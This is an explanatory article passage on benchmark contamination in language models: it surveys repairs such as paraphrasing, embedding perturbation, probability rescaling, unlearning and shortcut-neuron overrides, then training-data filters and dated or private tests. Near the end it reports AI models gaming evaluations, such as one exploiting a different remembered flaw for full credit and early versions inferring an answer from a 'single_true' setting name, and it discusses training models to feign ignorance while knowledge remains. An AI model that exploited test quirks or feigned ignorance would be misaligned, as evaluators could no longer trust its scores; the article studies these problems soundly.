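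The Cambridge researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase each question and its options three times, and averaged the tested model's probabilities over the three versions. They also averaged over three shuffles. The table shows the results for the Llama model on the leaked half of MMLU-Pro.

| Model and repair | Accuracy | KL divergence | Difference on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | 43.4% | 0 | 0 |
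| Exposed, no repair | 60.6% | 0.841 | 0.231 |
| Exposed, paraphrasing | 58.1% | 0.830 | 0.225 |
| Exposed, shuffling | 53.1% | 0.952 | 0.231 |
| Exposed, both | 51.8% | 0.958 | 0.230 |

Paraphrasing and shuffling together removed about half of the score inflation and lowered accuracy on the unleaked half by less than 1 point. But they also moved the model's probabilities further from those of the unexposed model, raising the KL divergence by 14%, and its probability on the right answer was no closer to the unexposed model's.

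The contrast was sharper on the MATH questions. The combined repair lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 77.4% to 58.5%, close to the unexposed model's 55.3%, but the KL divergence rose from 1.03 to 1.26 and the difference on the right answer rose from 0.27 to 0.31. The KL divergence also rose for the Qwen model on both tests.

This doesn't mean that shuffling strengthens the memory, because shuffling also disturbs a model's answers to questions it has never seen. On the unleaked half of MMLU-Pro, the Llama model's answers after shuffling had a KL divergence of 0.57 from its earlier answers, although accuracy changed by less than 1 point. Shuffling might change the unexposed model's answers too. Giving both models the same shuffled test, as the resistance measure does, would separate this disturbance from the remaining memory. Even so, a repair that disturbs the answers this much hasn't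 restored the unexposed model's answers to the original test.

### Altering the input without changing the words

*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) presents DeconIEP, a method that changes a question's embeddings instead of its wording. Embeddings are the lists of numbers into which a language model first turns each token. DeconIEP changes these numbers slightly, which is meant to disrupt the model's memory of the question while preserving the question's meaning.

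A second, much smaller network chooses the change *δ*(*x*) for each question *x*. The researchers train this network to bring the exposed model's output closer to that of a reference model, usually the version from before the fine-tuning that introduced the leak. If *e*(*x*) is the original embedding, *f* the exposed model and *g* the reference model, the main aim is to minimise the average of

KL(*f*(*e*(*x*) + *δ*(*x*)) ‖ *g*(*e*(*x*))),

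while no number in the embedding may change by more than a limit *ζ*, normally 0.001. A larger limit removes more contamination but does more damage to other answers.

Chai and colleagues tested this on models that had trained on each leaked question three times. On leaked MMLU questions, DeconIEP lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 89.2% to 45.8%, close to the unexposed model's 45.1%. It lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 92.1% to only 74.1%, compared with 57.6% for the unexposed model. Rewriting the questions lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy only to 88.6%.

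A repair can also lower a score too far. One competing method changes the activity of neurons that seem to support memorised answers. It lowered Qwen2.5's score on the leaked MMLU questions from 90.5% to 41.6%, which was further from the target of 67.0% than the original score. Without an unexposed model for comparison, an evaluator could have mistaken this for an excellent repair.

The two studies that tested DeconIEP found different losses in accuracy on unleaked questions. Chai and colleagues found losses of about 1 to 4 points on a benchmark unrelated to the leak. In the Cambridge experiment, the Llama model's accuracy on the unleaked half of MMLU-Pro fell from 42.2% to 32.0%.

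Much of this disagreement probably arises because the studies define an unexposed model differently. In Chai and colleagues' study, the unexposed model has trained on no questions from the benchmark, so any benefit from practising on similar questions counts as contamination. That benefit can be large. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The Cambridge researchers gave their unexposed model the same amount of practice on other questions, so removing that benefit counts as damage. DeconIEP pulls the exposed model towards a version that had no such practice, so we would expect lower accuracy on the unleaked half.

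A developer who wants to know how well a model would do on a benchmark it had not been prepared for needs the stricter definition. The Cambridge definition is better for finding out how the model would answer a particular question if it had never seen that question.

DeconIEP also requires access to the model's embeddings, which companies seldom give outsiders, and a suitable reference model. The reference model doesn't have to be perfectly clean, since Chai and colleagues got similar results with ones contaminated with up to 30% of the test.

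### Estimating memorisation from disagreement

The Cambridge researchers' own correction method, Uncertainty-Based Decontamination (UBD), does not need an unexposed model. It uses several exposed models to estimate how much of an answer's probability comes from memory, then rescales the probabilities. The researchers also use these rescaled probabilities to retrain the model, a form of unlearning.

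The researchers trained five exposed models on the same data, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples. A model that learned to solve a problem by practising many similar ones should solve it whatever the order. Memory of a single item depends more on when the model saw it, so the five models should disagree more about a memorised answer.

Let *α* be the unexposed model's probability on the right option divided by the exposed model's. For the robe, *α* is 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. An evaluator doesn't know the first number, so UBD estimates the ratio from *σ*, the standard deviation of the five exposed models' probabilities on the right option:

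*α̂* = 1 − 2*σ*.

The exposed model's probabilities *p̄* then become

*p̂*(*r*) = *α̂* · *p̄*(*r*) for the right option *r*, and

*p̂*(*y*) = *p̄*(*y*) · (1 − *p̂*(*r*)) / (1 − *p̄*(*r*)) for every other option *y*.

Suppose the five models assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.40 to the correct option, which have a standard deviation of about 0.25. Then *α̂* is 0.5, and the first model's 0.90 becomes 0.45. The combined probability of the other options rises from 0.10 to 0.55, so each is multiplied by 5.5. Probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.33, 0.165 and 0.055. The correct option is still the most probable, so the model's score on this question does not change.

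Disagreement predicted memorisation well. Among items where the exposed model gave the right option a probability of at least 0.5, disagreement-based estimates correlated with the true ratio at above 0.8. The log-probability of the right option, which detectors often use, had a correlation of barely 0.4.

The table compares rescaling with DeconIEP for the Llama model on MMLU-Pro. The targets are 43.4% on the leaked half and the original 42.2% on the unleaked half.

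| Repair | Accuracy, leaked half | KL divergence, leaked half | Difference on the right answer, leaked half | Accuracy, unleaked half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeconIEP | 42.7% | 0.620 | 0.219 | 32.0% |
| Rescaling every item | 43.7% | 0.560 | 0.148 | 30.0% |
| Rescaling only when the right option has at least 0.5 | 51.7% | 0.525 | 0.149 | 36.4% |

Rescaling brought the probabilities closer to the unexposed model's than any rewording did. For this model, it reduced the KL divergence by 33% or 38%, depending on the threshold, a little less than the "over 40%" the researchers describe. For Qwen on the same test, it reduced the divergence by more than half.

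Still, rescaling every item restored the score almost perfectly but left two-thirds of the original KL divergence. It's hard to know how much of the remainder matters, because the study doesn't report how far a single unexposed model is from the five-run average used as the reference. That distance would show how close a repair could reasonably get.

The main drawback is that rescaling every item lowered accuracy on unleaked questions from 42.2% to 30.0%. The five models can also disagree because a question is hard, and the formula treats that disagreement as a sign of memorization. If a model gives the right option 0.45 and a wrong one 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.20 is enough to lower the right option to 0.27 and raise the wrong one to 0.46. A threshold of 0.5 protects items like this one but removes less of the inflation.

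The rescaling formula needs the answer key to identify which option's probability to reduce. It never raises the right option's probability, so it can turn right answers into wrong ones but can't correct wrong ones. If exposure has made a model worse at some question, rescaling won't help.

Strong memorisation is a problem for a different reason. When every model has learned an answer thoroughly, their probabilities look much like those of models that can all work it out. If five models give the right option an average probability of 0.98, none can be below 0.90, and their standard deviation can't exceed 0.04. For the robe, the formula could then lower 0.98 only to about 0.90, far above the unexposed model's 0.60.

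Outsiders would also need the developer to release several versions of the exposed model, though the versions in this experiment differed only in a small set of added parameters. The method works only with a fixed list of options.

### Beyond the final answer

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) proposes a repair called RailCap for answers that a model writes out. On leaked questions, an exposed model's repeated answers tend to follow the path it takes when it always picks the most probable token. RailCap lowers the score of the next token on that path to the level of the second most probable token, which gives the model a better chance of leaving the path. Where exposed and unexposed models diverge, the token the unexposed model picks is the exposed model's second most probable token in about half of cases. In the other half, the cap alone doesn't make the unexposed model's token as probable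 as the memorised one.

UBD doesn't change the written reasoning, because it rescales the probabilities after the model has produced them. Even if the formula correctly changed the probability of 3 from 0.98 to 0.60 for the robe question, the exposed model's explanation could still start from the memorised answer. It could still include a claim that the model is 98% confident, or that hardly any ten-year-old would get the question wrong. The relative probabilities of the model's wrong answers would also stay as exposure had left them.

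Rewording and DeconIEP act before the model answers, so they could also affect its explanation, stated confidence and difficulty ratings. But the experiments recorded only which answers the models chose or how probable each answer was. A corrected score is therefore not evidence that the model's reasoning was restored, even when it equals the unexposed model's score.

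## Can unlearning remove the answers and keep the ability?

Unlearning changes a trained model's parameters so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Unlike rescaling, it could also change the model's explanations, stated confidence and difficulty ratings. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, but this costs too much for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper approximations.

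Most of their work concerns private, copyrighted or dangerous material that developers want a model to stop producing. If a model has memorised someone's phone number, the repair should leave it unable to give the number, because nobody can work out a phone number by reasoning. But the unexposed model gives the answer to the robe question, 3, with a probability of 0.60 because it can do the arithmetic. A repair that made the exposed model fail every time would leave it worse at the question than the unexposed model.

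*Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", defends the same standard for every kind of data: the right reference is a model trained on everything except the data to be removed. That model may still answer questions about the removed data, because the same information can appear elsewhere in the training set. It may also make up an answer where it lacks the facts, so neither result means that unlearning has failed.

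### What each method aims for

Researchers call the data to remove the forget set, *D*_f, and the data to keep the retain set, *D*_r. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. Training normally adjusts the parameters *w* to lower the loss ℓ(*x*, *w*) on each example *x*, whereas gradient ascent raises the average loss on the forget set:

*L*_GA = (1/|*D*_f|) Σ_{*x* ∈ *D*_f} ℓ(*x*, *w*).

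For a one-token answer, the loss is minus the logarithm of its probability. Raising the loss on the robe answer from 0.02 to 0.51 would lower its probability from 0.98 to 0.60. Unlearning should stop there, but nothing in the objective makes it stop. Each step pushes down the answer's raw score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so the push gets stronger as the probability falls. The factor is 0.02 at the start, 0.40 when the probability reaches 0.60, and almost 1 when the model hardly ever gives the answer.

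Several variants limit the damage. Gradient difference minimises −*L*_GA plus the ordinary loss on the retain set, so the model keeps training on what it should remember. Another penalises any change from the original model's predictions on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation compares the model with a frozen copy of itself and limits how far the objective can degrade it. These methods protect other knowledge or prevent a collapse, but none of them provides a way to tell that unlearning should stop at the unexposed model's 0.60.

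A different family of methods gives the model something else to write. The researchers replace each answer in the forget set with "I don't know" or similar, and train on the result:

*L*_PO = *L*(*D*_r, *w*) + *L*(*D*_f^idk, *w*).

This method, often called preference optimisation, has a definite end point, but refusal is the wrong end point for a test. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) presents a more recent method that preserves the original model's probabilities on the retain set but still trains the model to refuse on the forget set.

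The fourth approach trains the model towards corrected probabilities, known as soft targets. If *p̂*ᵢ(*y*) is the target for answer *y* to question *x*ᵢ, the loss over *N* questions is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σ_y *p̂*ᵢ(*y*) log *P*(*y* | *x*ᵢ; *w*).

This objective is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the targets. With a target of 0.60 for the robe answer, the push on its score starts at 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38 and falls to zero when the probability reaches 0.60. The objective can therefore lead to the unexposed model's behaviour if someone can supply the right targets.

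Without an unexposed model, the targets have to be estimates. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) takes them from the original model's outputs on held-out examples, which show how it behaves on material it has not seen. The method sets targets for a batch at a time, which may get the average right but can't show whether the unexposed model would have solved the robe question and failed the next one.

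### Training towards corrected probabilities

Sun and colleagues at the University of Cambridge estimated a target for each question using the rescaled probabilities from their correction method, which infers memorisation from disagreement among five exposed models. They then trained the exposed model towards these targets on the whole test, because a developer would seldom know which questions had leaked.

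The table shows the results with every item rescaled. The figures in brackets are the unexposed model's accuracy on the leaked items, and the KL divergence measures the distance from that model's probabilities.

| Model and test | Accuracy, leaked items | KL divergence, leaked items | Accuracy, unleaked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 60.6% → 52.1% (43.4%) | 0.84 → 0.52 | 42.2% → 33.3% |
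| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 69.4% → 57.5% (44.8%) | 1.38 → 0.61 | 46.0% → 38.0% |
| Llama, MATH | 77.4% → 65.3% (55.3%) | 1.03 → 0.37 | 54.6% → 47.8% |
| Qwen, MATH | 85.6% → 75.6% (65.8%) | 1.00 → 0.49 | 65.4% → 58.4% |

In all four cases, unlearning removed about half of the score inflation and between 38% and 65% of the divergence, but it also lowered accuracy on questions that had never leaked. On MMLU-Pro, Llama lost 8.5 points on the leaked half and 8.9 points on the unleaked half, so its accuracy advantage on the leaked half grew slightly. In the other three cases, that advantage shrank by 3 to 5 points.

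The fall in divergence is better evidence of a repair, because divergence compares the models question by question. But spreading the probabilities more evenly on every question could also reduce divergence, so part of the fall could come from a general loss of certainty. Sun and colleagues did not include a control that flattened all the probabilities by the same amount, which would have shown how much of the improvement was specific to memorised items.

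Unlearning sometimes hurt accuracy on unleaked questions less than rescaling the outputs did. On MATH, rescaling every item brought Llama's accuracy on leaked questions to within 1.5 points of the target but cut its accuracy on unleaked ones to 36.1%, compared with 47.8% after unlearning. The threshold of 0.5 on the right option's probability limited the damage from rescaling but made almost no difference when the researchers retrained Llama on MMLU-Pro.

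A developer who checked only a broad test of knowledge might miss this kind of damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) examined models that had been made to unlearn hazardous biology. One method lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score only from 58.7% to 57.6%, but lowered its score on 100 harmless questions about neighbouring topics from 98% to 47%. On the same questions, each of the five methods tried on Llama-3-8B lowered its score from 100% to below 50%. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and no human expert checked the biology ones, but a few bad questions are unlikely to explain drops this large.

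Unlearning a test could do less damage than unlearning a field of knowledge, because it removes only a set of answers. The questions most similar to a test question are its matched variants. If the model could no longer work out an order for 6 bolts of blue fibre after unlearning the robe question, unlearning would have removed the arithmetic along with the answer.

### Overriding shortcut neurons

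If memorised answers depended on a small part of the network, a researcher could disable only that part. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, looked for such "shortcut neurons", where a neuron is a single unit in the network with one activation for each token. They fine-tuned exposed and unexposed versions of LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and used two measures to choose neurons.

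The first is how much a neuron's activation *a* differs between the two versions when they read the last token of each question *x* in the leaked dataset *D*:

*S* = √[(1/|*D*|) Σₓ (*a*_exposed(*x*) − *a*_unexposed(*x*))²].

The second is what happens to accuracy when the base model's activations replace those of a group of neurons. If *A* is a version's accuracy before the replacement and *A*′ its accuracy afterwards, the score is

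*C* = (*A*_exposed − *A*′_exposed) + 1 − (*A*_unexposed − *A*′_unexposed).

A group of neurons has a high score, *C*, if replacing its activations lowers accuracy in the exposed version but not in the unexposed one. For example, if accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.30 in the exposed version and stayed at 0.20 in the unexposed one, *C* would be 1.5. The researchers tested neurons in groups of 512 and selected about 5,000 neurons (1.4% of the total in LLaMA2-7B and 1.1% in Mistral-7B).

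The evaluation runs the base model alongside the tested model on the same text and copies the base model's activations for these neurons into the tested model before each new token. This overrides the memory while the tested model runs but doesn't change its parameters. The table shows LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on the leaked half of the GSM8K test.

| What the model was fine-tuned on | Before | After |
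|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the base model) | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| General instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Leaked questions, one copy | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| Leaked questions, five copies | 80.0% | 30.2% |
| GSM8K training questions | 35.0% | 28.5% |

The method removed most of a very large inflation in scores, and replacing the same neurons also worked on other tests. In a model trained on five copies of MAWPS, another set of arithmetic problems, replacing these neurons lowered the MAWPS score from 83.2% to 38.5%. The base model scored 29.1%. The side effects were modest, with MMLU scores changing by less than 2 points and MAWPS scores by about 5 points at most in models that had not trained on MAWPS.

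The scores after the repair may be too low. The model fine-tuned on GSM8K's training questions lost 6.5 points, although it had not seen the test questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains from such fine-tuning to familiarity with the format and count their removal as a success. But some of the gain was probably real skill, because this model also scored 24.6% on a separate set of mathematics problems, compared with 16.7% for the base model. If an unexposed model is one that has practised on similar questions, its score on GSM8K would be nearer 35.0% than 20.2%, and the repaired models fall short of that.

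The method also needs a base model that has never seen the test. Zhu and colleagues assume theirs had not, but acknowledge they can't be sure. If the questions leaked during the original training, the base model has memorised them too, and copying its activations could restore the memory. Zhu and colleagues also report only accuracy, which *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) warns can hide differences on individual items.

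### What remains in the chain of thought

Everything so far concerns the final answer. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) studied whether unlearning also affects the written reasoning. It used 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, so the model could not have learned the answers elsewhere. GPT-4o wrote a chain of thought for each answer, modelled on the way DeepSeek-R1 reasons about real authors. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the questions, answers and chains of thought, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

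They scored forgetting from 0 to 1, separately for the answer and the reasoning. For the reasoning, they compared each of the *M* sentences *s*\*ⱼ in the original chain of thought with the most similar sentence *s*ᵢ in the new one:

similarity = (1/*M*) Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(*s*ᵢ, *s*\*ⱼ).

This finds remembered steps even if the model changes their order. The researchers calculated the similarity once from shared words and once from meaning, and had GPT-4o judge how much of the answer the reasoning still revealed. They subtracted each of the three scores from 1 and took the harmonic mean of the differences, which is low if any one difference is low. The table shows the results for unlearning two authors (40 questions).

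| Training | Answer forgotten | Reasoning forgotten | Other knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the answer | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Gradient ascent on the reasoning | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| "I don't know" as the answer only | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| "I don't know" as both reasoning and answer | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Reasoning that ends in "I don't know" | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

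The clearest case is the third row, where the model had learned to end with "I don't know" but its chain of thought still contained most of what it was supposed to have forgotten. Gradient ascent worked better on the reasoning than on the answer, perhaps because the model relied on those steps to reach the answer. Forgetting more authors was harder. With 10% of authors in the forget set, the last method scored 0.39 for answers and 0.18 for reasoning.

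Skipping the reasoning could also bring answers back. Yoon and colleagues made the models answer after a chain of thought that was empty or contained only a short phrase. The model trained to write "I don't know" for both its reasoning and its answer seemed to have forgotten everything by the fourth pass through the data, but its answers still overlapped heavily with the correct ones when it had to answer immediately. The training had changed what it wrote in the usual format but left much of the knowledge in place.

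These scores don't show how closely any model resembled a model never trained on text about the authors. Before fine-tuning, the model's answers to these questions already had a word overlap of 0.40 with the correct ones, presumably because the questions supply names and common phrases. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.74. Unlearning should therefore bring the overlap back to about 0.40, but the forgetting score keeps rising as the overlap falls below that towards 0.

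Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, point out that the measures also give a chain of thought credit for being unlike the original even if it is gibberish. When they repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, models trained with gradient ascent or its variants were still judged to give away the forgotten facts in at least 62% of their answers.

They also tested R²MU, a method from *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) for models that reason in writing. It pushes the model's internal states towards random values when the model reasons about the forgotten material, and uses mathematics problems to preserve its general reasoning. None of the answers leaked, but a test for leaks alone would have missed that the model wrote incoherent text or never finished its reasoning in 95–100% of cases.

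### Learning to look ignorant

Yoon and colleagues recommend Reasoned IDK, the method in the last row of the table. GPT-4o writes chains of thought that start with sensible reasoning about the question, become less certain and end with some form of "I don't know". They then train the unlearning model on these texts. When the model had to forget two authors, this method had the best average score of the three "I don't know" methods, and the model still produced orderly reasoning.

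The method teaches the wrong behaviour for a test question. A model trained this way on the robe question might write that the white fibre depends on the blue, that it is unsure what "half that much" refers to, and that it can't give a total. The unexposed model would work out a total, rightly or wrongly, and would rarely, if ever, give up. GPT-4o made up the hesitation, so we can't learn from it where the unexposed model would have had trouble.

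Training a model to be baffled by a question would also distort the other measures. The model may state low confidence and rate the question as hard for ten-year-olds, but both figures would come from the training text. If it could still produce the answer when made to skip the reasoning, its explanation would be unfaithful. An instruction to feign ignorance has similar faults, but an evaluator can remove it.

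Even when asked about invented authors, a model that had never seen the facts wouldn't necessarily refuse to answer. Maccoby and Wang count made-up details as a failure, whereas *Position* (2026) expects them from a model that lacks the facts. Maccoby and Wang's method uses a detector to check each sentence of the reasoning for forgotten facts. When it finds one, the method cuts the text there and inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards a refusal. The model refused every question in the forget set, with its parameters unchanged. That may suit a company that has to keep someone's details private, but a test score made up of refusals doesn't measure ability.

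*Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, describes an even simpler method for passing TOFU, the benchmark on which *R-TOFU* builds. A filter replaces the answer with an apology if a forgotten author's name appears in the question or the answer. This filter solves the benchmark almost perfectly without any unlearning.

A better target for the written reasoning would be a sample of the unexposed model's solutions, with mistakes included as often as that model makes them. This would extend soft targets from the answer to the explanation. But a developer who has the unexposed model can simply test that model instead.

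### Hidden or gone

Unlearning can change a model's outputs a great deal while changing its internal states little. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) used several current methods to remove 100 of 1,000 categories from an image classifier. Some of the resulting models came close to a retrained model in accuracy, but all of them still resembled the original model more than the retrained one internally. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise reports that unlearning can seem successful from a model's outputs even when the model isn't internally consistent with a retrained one.

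Forgotten material can also return when a model trains on something related. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this extra training may teach the answers afresh, although researchers often take their return as proof that they were never removed. The researchers took a small model released before TOFU and fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It then did better on questions about other invented authors it had not been trained on, so the questions evidently contain clues that carry over from one author to another. A fair test would give the same extra training to a model that had never seen the material and check whether the unlearned model improves faster.

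*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) includes a reference model that never saw the facts to be forgotten. The researchers teach one model two sets of invented facts together, one to forget and one to keep, then repeat the training without the facts to forget to produce the reference model. The set to keep rules out the trivial solution of going back to the version saved before this training. That version doesn't know the facts to forget, but its average loss on the facts to keep is 6.6, compared with 2.4 for the reference model. A developer who discovers a leaked test late in training faces the same problem, because an earlier checkpoint lacks everything the model has learned since.

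Hidden traces left after unlearning matter less for test answers than for a dangerous recipe, because a model's reasoning is answer-blind if its outputs match those of a model that never saw the answers, even if traces remain. But the match may not last. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that the advantage from leaked questions could disappear and then return after further training on clean problems, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison after each new stage of training.

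### Confidence and difficulty after unlearning

Nobody seems to have unlearned a benchmark and then compared the model's stated confidence, difficulty ratings and explanations with those of an unexposed version. The closest study on confidence is *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026), but its purpose was to train a probe that uses a model's internal states to estimate the probability that its answer is right. Such a probe needs examples of the model being unsure, which are hard to find when the model gets nearly every available question right.

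They used unlearning, by gradient ascent with early stopping, to make three models less certain on the SciQ science questions, which the models may well have seen in training. They then trained probes on the altered models and applied them to the original models on two harder tests. These probes had better Brier scores than ordinary probes in 10 of 12 comparisons. On GPQA, where Llama-3.1-8B answered only 25% of the questions correctly, the probe's Brier score improved from 0.49 to 0.32 when it read the model's state after the answer.

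This suggests that uncertainty after unlearning has something in common with real uncertainty. It doesn't show that the altered models were as confident about SciQ as unexposed ones would have been, and Hager and colleagues say they were not trying to imitate a retrained model. Switching off random parts of the network while collecting the probe's training examples worked even better, improving the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The benefit may therefore come from making the model worse in a suitable way, and may not require removing its memory of particular questions.

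Unlearning has had mixed results in simple classifiers. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), an image classifier's confidence on unlearned pictures moved towards its confidence on pictures it had never seen, as it should. In *Delete and Retain* (2025), a document classifier that had unlearned a whole category remained highly confident about those documents but assigned them to another category. Both studies measured the probabilities of fixed labels, which may not behave like a percentage that a language model states in words.

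Difficulty ratings should be the easiest of the missing measurements to add. The Cambridge experiment already produced exposed, unexposed and unlearned versions of the same models, and comparing their ratings would not require results from real students. The main obstacle is that models with 3 billion parameters may not give meaningful ratings.

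## How can a test be built so that the model has not seen the answers?

No repair reliably restores the behaviour of a model that never saw the answers, so it is better to keep them out of training. Developers can filter tests out of their training data, and evaluators can write questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. Both help, but filters miss reworded copies, and the model may have been trained on questions very similar to the new ones.

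### Filtering the training data

Anthropic used three filters for Claude Opus 4.5. The first removed any document that contained at least five exact question-answer pairs from a test. This catches copies of multiple-choice tests but misses a page that quotes only four of the questions.

The second filter is for longer items, which seldom appear whole in one document. It splits documents and tests into every run of 20 consecutive tokens, and drops a document if more than 40% of its runs overlap with a test. It can miss copies with small edits. A question of 60 tokens contains 41 such runs, and changing only the 20th and 40th tokens leaves only one intact. If the robe question is 20 tokens long, it has a single run, so replacing "robe" with "cloak" removes the match.

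The third filter looks for marker strings, also called canary strings. These are arbitrary sequences of characters that some authors put in their benchmark files so that developers can recognise the files and leave them out. The filter works only if the marker stays with the question. Someone who copies a question into a forum post will probably omit the marker, and so will a model that writes out a solution.

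Anthropic's staff then searched the remaining data for fragments of the tests and found little contamination for many of them. But reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had passed all three filters, which probably explains how Claude reached 237. A reworded question no longer shares long runs of words with the original, and a solution may not repeat the question at all. Anthropic recommends that authors put markers in new tests and that people who run them mark the models' responses, though this won't help with the unmarked copies already online.

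A filter could compare meanings instead of words, as Spiesberger and colleagues did in their search of Olmo 3's training data. They needed about two days on eight processors to convert 260 gigabytes of text into a form they could compare, which was only 1% of the data for the main stage of training. Deleting everything with the same meaning as a test item would also remove useful material. If MBPP included an exercise on flattening a nested list, for example, deleting all code that does this would make the model a worse programmer.

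### Estimating what got through

Developers now sometimes try to measure the contamination their filters missed, and report the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reported signs of memorisation in the Verified, Pro and Multilingual versions of SWE-bench. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions from the original fix.

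To find such cases, another Claude model compared every attempted solution with the original fix and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model had memorised the fix. Evidence included distinctive comments and copied code that could have been written in other ways. The Claude judge was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also looked for long stretches of copied comments. If either method flagged any model's attempt at a task, Anthropic treated that task as possibly memorised.

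Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the flagged tasks, using every possible threshold for the judge's estimate. At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The original leads ranged from 9.5 points on Multilingual to 24.4 on Pro, so most of each lead remained.

This is good evidence that copying doesn't explain why Mythos Preview beat the older model, but weaker evidence of what Mythos Preview would have scored without exposure. A model that remembers the idea behind a fix but writes its own code would pass the screening, and Anthropic had no unexposed version of Mythos Preview to compare against to see how often that happened.

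Anthropic found that the training data contained most of the question-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its staff wrote matched variants of 100 questions by hand, for instance asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored higher on the variants than on the originals, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation had little effect. But the variants may have been slightly easier, which could hide an advantage from having memorised the originals. Many may also have reused a chart that the model already knew.

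Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, another test of images and text, because many of its images were in the training data and few of its questions could be turned into comparable variants. For BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, Anthropic had Mythos Preview answer without searching or extended reasoning. The model got 24.0% right, but some of its replies were long and contained deduction. Among replies of at most 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were right, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. Memorisation could still have a larger effect on the score, since a model might recognise a remembered answer in its search results even if it couldn't produce that answer without searching.

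### Dated and private tests

If an event took place after a model's knowledge cutoff, questions about it can't have been in the training data. The USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2026 came after Mythos Preview's cutoff, and the model scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the three AI judges that graded the proofs were Anthropic's own models, but Google's Gemini found no problems in 58 of the 60 solutions. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, which has a cutoff of May 2026, on the International Mathematical Olympiad held that July.

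Such competitions have only six problems each, and their difficulty varies from year to year. Their problems also remain unseen only until developers train the next model. A model's training cutoff can be unclear too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some subjects the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. A question from summer 2025 could therefore predate the model's cutoff in one subject but not in another.

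OpenAI used a dated test alongside a public one when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra. ExploitBench measures whether a model can exploit 41 known security flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different one and used it to break in instead. The benchmark gave full credit for this, although recalling another flaw is different from recalling the answer to the task.

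OpenAI then built a new set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives the scores:

| Model | ExploitBench | New flaws only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Astra's 61-point drop shouldn't be attributed to contamination, because nobody matched the old and new flaws for difficulty. OpenAI also describes the new results as rates of full control over the program, whereas the original score gives partial credit for intermediate steps. The comparison between models is more informative. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was larger on the new flaws, so memory of old flaws doesn't explain that lead.

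Test makers can also keep the questions private. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on the public test puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, as well as on the ones meant for training. The model's system card at first showed its scores on the public test, but Anthropic later replaced them with scores on a semi-private set that it hadn't used in training.

Questions based on unpublished work are safer still. OpenAI had scientists write 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps in case the model had seen it. In another test, the model must predict how mutations affect a well-known protein. Because the model may already know the measurements for the well-studied mutations, OpenAI gave it those as examples and tested it only on the others.

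A private test can still give away its answers. In one OpenAI test, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of Astra worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true".

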